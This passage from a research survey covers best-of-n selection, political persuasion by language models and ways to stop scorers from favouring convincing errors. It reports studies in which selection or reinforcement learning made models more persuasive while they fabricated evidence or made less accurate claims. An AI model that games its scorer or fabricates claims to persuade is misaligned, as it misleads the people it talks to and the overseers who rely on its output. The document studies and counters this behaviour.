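In the largest experiment on this question, choosing the most persuasive of 12 replies made two open models more persuasive but lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by about 2 percentage points. The gain in persuasiveness was smaller for commercial models, and any change in their accuracy was too small to detect. The false claims probably contributed little to the models' persuasiveness, although the evidence for this is weaker.

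These results come from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. In three experiments, 42,357 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Some took part more than once, bringing the total number of participations to 76,977.

Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. One policy was that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The team instructed the model to argue for the policy, and nobody argued against it, as in consultancy. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. More than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained when the team contacted participants again a month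 later.

### Best-of-n with persuasion as the goal

The second and third experiments tested selection. The team first fine-tuned GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off at successive turns and trained the model to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be. They also trained it to make related predictions, such as what the participant would write next, to keep it from fitting quirks of the training data.

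At every turn of the new conversations, the reward model then picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive, from 12 candidates in the second experiment and 20 in the third.

Here, best-of-n selection is explicitly used to persuade. The scorers in earlier sections were mostly meant to favour correct or helpful answers, so a high score for a convincing falsehood was an error. This reward model was not trained for accuracy, and a false reply that changed someone's mind would count as a success. Selection could therefore reduce accuracy even when the scorer worked as intended.

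The participants' own ratings showed whether selection had worked. Using their ratings avoids a weakness of the main debate experiment, in which the same model both selected and judged the arguments.

To measure accuracy, the team had GPT-4o extract 466,769 factual claims from more than 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and the 81% of claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers.

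### How selection changed accuracy

The table compares selected replies with unselected ones. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Models and number of candidates | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims per conversation | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, 12 | +2.32 | +1.15 | −2.22 |
| Developer-trained models, 12 | −0.08* | +0.11* | −1.20* |
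| Developer-trained models, 20 | +0.80 | +0.32* | −0.30* |

The open models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, which the team had trained for ordinary conversation. Selection raised the smaller model's persuasive effect from 5.9 to 9.0 points, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The team assigned participants to conditions at random, so the comparison is good evidence that selection caused both the gain in persuasion and the loss of accuracy.

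Suppose a conversation contains five claims, about the average in the second experiment, and three-quarters of them are accurate. Adding 1.15 claims and lowering the accurate share by 2.22 percentage points would raise the number of accurate claims from about 3.8 to 4.5 and the number of inaccurate ones from about 1.3 to 1.7. The number of inaccurate claims would therefore grow by a larger percentage.

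The loss of accuracy is small enough for errors in the fact-checking to matter. The professional fact-checkers reviewed only messages from GPT-4o, so they checked none of the selected Llama replies. If selection favoured specific claims that are hard to confirm online, the automated checker may have marked some true claims as inaccurate.

The developer-trained models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o. Averaged over both experiments, selection increased their persuasive effect by 0.63 points, a smaller gain than for the open models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is because the developer-trained models' replies vary less, so the reward model has less to choose between.

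The arithmetic supports this suggestion. If persuasiveness is normally distributed, the best of 12 replies is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.9. Halving the standard deviation halves the possible gain, and going from 12 to 20 candidates recovers little of that loss. Low variation could also explain why accuracy hardly changed, since selection can't lower accuracy much if all the candidates are about equally accurate.

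For the open models, a larger share of claims was wrong with 12 candidates than with one. In that sense, the results support claim (c), that the selected output is wrong more often as n grows. The experiment didn't test values in between, so it can't show the shape of the trend. It also didn't test claim (b), that the surviving errors are more convincing than usual, because the team measured the effect of whole conversations, not which claims people believed. The crowd-workers who sometimes preferred selected sycophantic replies provide more direct evidence on claim (b).

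### Larger drops that selection did not cause

The study is better known for finding much larger losses of accuracy, which came from differences in prompts and models. One of the eight prompts, the information prompt, told the model to persuade by presenting facts and evidence.

| Comparison | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: August 2024 version → March 2025 version | 8.6 → 11.8 | 89% → 76% |
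| GPT-4o (March 2025): other prompts → information prompt | 11.8 → 15.4 | 78% → 62% |
| GPT-4.5: other prompts → information prompt | 10.5 → 15.5 | 82% → 72% |
| Grok-3: other prompts → information prompt | 9.0 → 11.8 | 73% → 45% |

The first row reflects changes OpenAI made when training the newer version, while the other rows reflect a change of instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate, but selection contributed only a small part of that pattern.

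Training on persuasive examples doesn't always make a model less truthful. Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment raised the accurate share of their claims by 4.9 points and had no clear effect on persuasion. Many of those conversations came from GPT-4o, which had been more accurate than Llama in that experiment, so the Llama models may have picked up some of its accuracy.

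Selection might reduce accuracy more if the reward model could choose among replies written under different prompts. It only compared replies written under the same prompt, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing across prompts would be more persuasive. Such a system would probably favour replies written under the information prompt, which was the most persuasive of the eight. Selection would then cause some of the larger accuracy losses in the table.

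The team also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training method. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, or roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation. The average across all conversations was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or roughly one per conversation.

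### Were the false claims what changed people's minds?

The gain in persuasion and the loss of accuracy could have separate causes. Hackenburg and colleagues find some evidence that the false claims are a by-product of packing replies with factual claims. On this account, such replies persuade people, so the reward model scores them highly. Models that make many claims also tend to get a larger share of them wrong.

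The first part of this account has good support. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and 75% among developer-trained models.

However, the number of claims explains the effect of prompts better than the effect of selection. Selection added 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 points of persuasion, or 15% of the 2.32-point gain. The true figure may be higher, because the prompts differed in more than the number of claims they produced. Even so, much of the gain probably came from other features of the selected replies, such as which facts they used or how well they answered the participant.

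The extra claims may not explain all of the lost accuracy either. The accurate share fell by about 1.9 points per added claim with selection, compared with 0.6 to 1.3 points with the information prompt in the developer-trained models. This comparison is rough because the models differ, but the reward model may have favoured replies with less accurate claims as well as replies with more claims.

A more direct test used the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Some participants talked to a version with the information prompt, and others to a version that was also told to use fabricated information. This instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points, about as much as selection had. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a gain of more than 0.3 points. If falsehoods were the main reason selection worked, a similar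 increase in falsehoods should have raised persuasion more clearly here.

The instruction in this test changed accuracy so little that we can learn almost nothing from the result about heavy fabrication. Also, a model told to fabricate will produce weak falsehoods as well as persuasive ones, whereas selection keeps only the replies that the reward model scores as most persuasive. The selected falsehoods could therefore be more persuasive than those in the test.

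Hackenburg and colleagues also compared all the experimental conditions to see whether inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. They found no added benefit in any of the four sets of conversations they analysed. In two sets, more inaccurate claims went with significantly less persuasion, given the same total number of claims. In the third experiment, for example, an additional accurate claim went with a gain of 0.31 points, while an additional inaccurate one went with almost no gain.

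Differences between models could produce this result even if people never noticed a false claim. In the first experiment, only 40% of the smallest model's claims were accurate, and it moved opinion by 1.2 points. That model had only half a billion parameters, so it was probably unpersuasive for many reasons besides its errors. The analysis is evidence against the idea that falsehoods drive persuasion in general, but it can't show how persuasive a given model would be if its false claims were true.

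The problem is easier to fix if false claims are only a by-product, because a developer could then remove them and lose little persuasive power. If the false claims help persuade people, anyone who wants to persuade has a reason to keep them. A direct test would use the same reward model to choose only among replies without false claims and measure how much of the 2.32-point gain remained.

### Training a model to persuade a simulated juror

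In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of selection and found a closer link between fabrication and persuasion. They trained two small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. Another language model played a juror and, after each of three arguments, gave the probability that it would convict. Training rewarded the prosecutor for raising that probability.

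The juror in the main test was hard to persuade and started at a 10% probability of conviction. The smaller prosecutor raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after 100 training steps. Over the same period, the number of fabricated claims, meaning evidence not on the list, rose from about one per case to more than six.

Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found that false information was associated with greater persuasion, even after they accounted for differences between cases, prompts and models. Some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with it. When the team penalised fabrication and ten other manipulative tactics during training, the models used them less than half as often as before training, but their persuasiveness grew by only about a quarter. This suggests that the manipulative tactics had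 accounted for some of the persuasion, but the penalty also covered threats and other forms of pressure, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fabrication.

The two studies may have reached different results because arguments that persuade a simulated juror may not persuade a person. The methods also differ in how much they can change a model's output. Choosing from 12 candidates can make a given reply at most 12 times as likely at any one turn, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. By the end of training against the stubborn juror, nearly every case included false information.

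Some of the fabrication was not deliberate deception. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether fabricated claims were true, the models accepted some of them, and did so more often as training went on. The models were also more likely to accept a claim when asked during the trial than outside it.

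## What weakens the pull toward persuasive falsehood?

Developers can weaken the pull by selecting less strictly, distrusting unusual answers with high scores, checking whether candidates agree, or improving the scorer. These methods often prevent the worst losses when there are many candidates, but a convincing error can still get past each of them. A formal checker removes the advantage of persuasive writing, but only for claims that someone can state in a formal language.

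### Selecting less strictly

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates. In the second section's worked example, 60% of answers are correct, 38% are plainly wrong and 2% are convincing errors that score highest. Best-of-4 picks a correct answer 90% of the time, while best-of-64 does so only 27% of the time. But a small pool may contain no correct answer to a hard question, so other methods keep the large pool and limit how strongly the score affects the choice.

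Soft best-of-n chooses partly at random. It returns answer i with probability:

exp(λrᵢ) / (exp(λr₁) + … + exp(λrₙ))

When λ is 0, the method is equally likely to pick any candidate, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 1 and the scores from the triangle example in the first section, it picks the overrated answer B 51% of the time and the correct answer A about a quarter of the time. It picks one of the other two wrong answers the rest of the time, so it protects less against plain errors than ordinary best-of-n does.

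In the worked example, soft best-of-64 with λ = 1.5 is right about 78% of the time. That is far more often than ordinary best-of-64 but less often than best-of-4, which needs only a sixteenth as many candidates.

Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. It is meant to approximate the form of soft selection that achieves the highest average score for a given KL divergence. Computing that form exactly would require summing over every answer the generator could write. Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of it when scores are uniformly distributed.

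That efficiency concerns the score, so true quality can still fall. In the worked example, accuracy under Best-of-Poisson peaks at 87% with an average of about five candidates and falls to 28% with an average of 64.

Each method therefore needs a well-chosen setting. HedgeTune, also by Khalaf and colleagues, finds one from a sample of answers that have both the scorer's ratings and a measure of true quality. The second measure could come from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune converts the scores to percentiles and looks for the setting at which a small change no longer affects true quality. For best-of-n, it solves:

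∫ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, for u from 0 to 1

Here r(u) is the true quality of an answer at score percentile u, and the left side is the slope of the expected-quality curve from the third section. In the worked example, the solution is n ≈ 4.1, which rounds to 4. For soft best-of-n, the rule means raising λ until higher scores no longer go with higher quality among the returned answers.

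Khalaf and colleagues tested this on the 60,000 responses described in the second section, using a score they had made misleading at the top. With around 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% higher expected quality than best-of-n, even when the score was misleading only among the top 5% of responses. With small trained reward models, a well-chosen λ also kept quality from falling below its peak as n grew.

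HedgeTune depends heavily on the calibration sample. A small sample can easily miss rare convincing errors, and HedgeTune will then not detect a need to stop. It will also stop too late if the measure of true quality overrates the same falsehoods as the scorer does.

The equation's solution can also be misleading. If quality falls and then rises with n, the slope is zero where quality is lowest. If quality changes direction more than once, as in the third section's counterexample, the search may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Plotting estimated quality over the whole range of n would reveal both problems.

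### Distrusting unusual high scores

Best-of-n can make a rare answer up to n times as likely as it was under the generator. InferenceTimePessimism, a method by Huang and colleagues, sets a limit that doesn't grow with the number of candidates. It works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight w = max{(r − t)/β, 0}, where r is its score and β is a chosen constant. Set the cut-off t so that the weights average 1.
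3. Go through a fresh set of N answers, or reuse the first set, and accept each answer with probability w/M. Here M = (R_max − t)/β, the weight of an answer with the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one further draw.

The procedure never accepts an answer that scores below the cut-off, t. Above t, an answer's chance of acceptance grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds t. Selection can make an answer at most about M times as likely as it was under the generator, and M depends on β, not on the number of outputs, N.

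The table applies the rule to the worked example for very large N. Plain errors score 0, correct answers score 1 and convincing errors score 2.

| β | Cut-off t | Plain errors accepted | Correct answers accepted | Convincing errors accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 0% | 22% | 100% | 87% |
| 0.64 | 0.00 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 94% |
| 2.00 | −1.36 | 40% | 70% | 100% | 71% |

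With β = 0.64, the method is more accurate than best-of-4 and needs about three draws on average to find an acceptable answer. It still accepts any convincing error it draws, but these are rare, so it usually accepts a correct answer first. If β is too small, the method behaves like best-of-n with a very large n, and if β is too large, it accepts plain errors too.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with 8,192 candidates from Phi-3-Mini. The figures show the change from single-draw accuracy, as a percentage of that accuracy.

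| Benchmark and scorer | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GSM8K, ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| MMLU mathematics and chemistry, OASST | −5.6% | −0.7% |
| MATH, OASST | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| MATH, ArmoRM | +21.7% | +26.7% |

The clearest benefit came on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest scorer, where the method prevented a loss but produced almost no gain. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The results also use the best β for each case, and a developer would need some correct answers to find it.

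*From Curiosity to Caution* argues that this method is too conservative because it restrains all high-scoring answers, including good ones that are slightly unusual. The paper instead proposes penalising each answer according to how unusual it looks. A small network learns to predict how the reward model internally represents the generator's ordinary answers. It predicts poorly when an answer differs from those it trained on, so its error indicates how unusual the answer is. The method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of the squared error from each answer's score and returns the answer with the highest adjusted score.

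Training the network requires prompts but no labels. In the experiments, the network trained only on GSM8K prompts, and Llama-3.2-3B wrote 512 candidates per question for OASST to score.

| Benchmark | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

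The last column shows that adding the reward model improved on the penalty alone by less than a point on GSM8K and made results worse on the other benchmarks. Most of the improvement therefore came from preferring ordinary answers rather than from getting more information from the reward model.

On a problem about how much laundry three people do, a wrong answer scored highest among 1,000 candidates. It was long and methodical but halved the wrong person's amount. The penalty moved it to 996th place. The answer also lacked the required final line, so the penalty may have responded to its format and not to the mistake. The penalty might miss a convincing error in the usual format, and it could keep a correct solution from being chosen because its method is unusual.

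The network also has to be bad at predicting unusual answers. Larger versions predicted the representations more accurately, including those of unusual answers, which made them less useful for selection. When the network learned to predict random features instead of the reward model's own, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 75%.

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule that returns a random answer from the N/M highest-scoring of N candidates. With M = 4 and 1,000 candidates, it picks at random from the best 250. The rule behaves much like best-of-4, and drawing more candidates no longer makes the selection stricter.

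In the worked example with a very large pool, the top quarter consists of all the convincing errors, which make up 2% of the pool, and correct answers, which make up 23%. Accuracy is therefore 92%. It falls to 68% in the top sixteenth (M = 16) and to zero in the top 2% (M = 50), which contains only convincing errors.

Sriraman and Block prove a performance guarantee that does not weaken as N grows, but M still needs tuning. They expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the main method wherever developers don't need that guarantee.

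### Using agreement among samples

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, does not use scores. The system draws many solutions and returns the most common final answer. Persuasive writing gives a solution no advantage because each solution counts as one vote. In the worked example, 60% of the solutions reach the correct answer, so voting would approach 100% accuracy.

Voting fails when the generator produces one particular wrong answer more often than the correct one, and drawing more samples then makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Suppose that 30% of solutions are correct, 40% share one wrong answer and the rest are scattered. A single draw is right 30% of the time, a vote among 100 solutions is right about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is almost never right.

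Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as more solutions are sampled, voting accuracy approaches the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct. They measured this limit using 256 solutions from Llama-3.2-1B to each problem in MATH-500. At least one solution had the correct answer for 88% of the problems, but voting chose it for only 45%. Voting accuracy had nearly levelled off by 64 solutions.

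A correct answer doesn't need an outright majority to win. The model solved only 20% of the problems more than half the time, so in over half of the successful votes, the correct answer won without a majority because the errors were scattered. Voting therefore works best when a generator makes many different mistakes and worst when many of its mistakes come from the same misunderstanding.

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines voting with scores. Best-of-n may return different answers when repeated with new samples. If the correct answer is the most likely result, a vote over many repetitions should find it more reliably than one run.

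Repeating best-of-n from scratch would be expensive, so the method reuses one pool of N scored solutions:

1. Draw m solutions from the pool at random, allowing repeats, with m smaller than N.
2. Record the final answer of the highest-scoring solution in this group.
3. Repeat about 10,000 times and return the answer that won most often.

The resampling needs no further calls to the generator or scorer. Suppose the pool has 100 solutions and each group contains m = 10 of them. The top-scoring solution appears in only 10% of the groups. If it is wrong and the next nine all reach the correct answer, the correct answer wins at least 56% of the groups. An isolated convincing error therefore loses to several good solutions that score slightly lower.

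The groups must be small for this to work. With m = 100, the top solution would appear in about 63% of the groups and win every group it appeared in, so the method would always return the same answer as best-of-n.

Rakhsha and colleagues' method was more accurate than best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of five benchmarks, three generators and two reward models. Best-of-n left room for improvement because it was often unreliable. On about 175 of 500 mathematics questions, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of success.

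The method can also reinforce a persuasive falsehood. In the worked example, best-of-16 is right 72% of the time, so with m = 16 and a large pool the vote would almost always be correct. But best-of-64 is right only 27% of the time, so if the convincing errors shared one final answer, with m = 64 the method would return that answer almost every time.

Both kinds of voting also need answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Agreement between two essays or two proofs is rarely clear enough to count.

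### Auditing and improving the judge

If the scorer is an LLM judge, a developer can first check whether it is good at the choice it has to make. Landesberg measures this with the recovery rate:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's choice − average quality of a random choice) / (average quality of the best choice − average quality of a random choice)

In the best-of-4 test from the first section, GPT-5's recovery was 21%. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within a prompt. The overall figure was misleading because 81% of the variation in reference grades came from differences between prompts.

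Easy comparisons also make a judge look better. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing between similar answers.

On a separate sample of 500 prompts, other judges varied widely:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
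| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Using a better judge is therefore effective, but recalibrating a weak one is not. Rescaling the grades without changing their order raised overall correlation by about 23% on average but had almost no effect on recovery, because best-of-n depends on the order.

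Most of the candidates in these tests came from different models or system prompts. Landesberg also ran a trial on 24 prompts in which one generator wrote all the candidates, as in ordinary best-of-n. Overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2%. That figure is uncertain with so few prompts, but it suggests that developers should audit a judge on the kind of candidates it will score in practice.

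Comparing answers side by side can help. In the best-of-2 test from the first section, side-by-side comparison raised recovery from 21% to 61%. When GPT-5 directly compared pairs to which it had given equal grades but whose reference grades differed, it nearly always chose one answer, and about 78% of those choices were right. GPT-5 could often detect which answer was better, but its grades were too coarse to reflect the difference.

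The benefit did not reliably extend to larger pools. In a stricter best-of-4 test, where the judge compared every pair and Landesberg accounted for the cost, side-by-side comparison did worse than grading each output separately, with both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5. Side-by-side comparison also can't correct a judge that finds a falsehood more convincing than the truth. Debate can give such a judge an opposing case, subject to the conditions described earlier.

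Another approach is to check whether answers to related questions support one another. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write both honest and deliberately "incorrect but convincing" solutions to hard mathematics problems. They grouped the solutions into sets of about five on closely related problems. The judge was Qwen3-0.6B, a model far weaker than GPT-5.

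The researchers first added up the log-probabilities that the judge assigned to each solution on its own. The deceptive solutions scored higher, so choosing by this measure would have favoured them. They then calculated a coherence score for each set:

coherence score = log P(all solutions together) − [log P(solution 1) + log P(solution 2) + …]

This score measures how much easier the solutions are to predict when the judge reads them together. Honest solutions scored higher. One possible reason is that correct solutions to related problems rely on the same facts and methods, while each false solution needs its own invented step.

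Qiu and colleagues call these results preliminary. The baseline used log-probabilities, so the test doesn't show that coherence would beat a judge with detailed grading instructions. A shared misconception could also make a set of false solutions coherent. Because the score applies to a set, using it in best-of-n would mean choosing answers to several related questions together.

### Replacing the judge with a formal checker

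A formal checker such as Lean takes a theorem and proof written in a formal language and checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the stated assumptions and earlier results. It ignores comments and explanatory prose, so unless the checker has a bug, an invalid proof fails however convincing the accompanying explanation is.

If a verifier never accepts a wrong solution, the ceiling formula in the fourth section gives 100% accuracy among accepted solutions, however rarely the generator succeeds. If one attempt in 1,000 is a valid proof, the system needs about 1,000 attempts on average to find one, but the extra attempts don't make a false proof more likely to pass. A search can therefore use very many candidates without the losses seen with reward models.

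Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, an AI system might search for a Lean proof that a fast algorithm exists for 3-SAT. This is the logic problem of deciding whether variables can each be set to true or false to satisfy a set of conditions, each involving three variables.

The formal statement has to define an algorithm and its running time. A faulty definition might allow a different program for each number of variables, with no limit on the program's size. Each program could then look up its answers in a table covering every possible question with that many variables. The checker could accept a proof that such programs are fast, but the proof would not show that one fast algorithm works for any number of variables.

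Selection can reintroduce the original problem at this stage. If a language model translates a question into several formal statements and the system keeps whichever one it can prove, it will favour translations that are accidentally too easy to prove. The extreme case is a statement with contradictory assumptions, because anything follows from a contradiction. Someone must therefore check the statement, its definitions and any added axioms separately from the proof. These are usually much shorter than the proof, but checking them requires understanding the original question.
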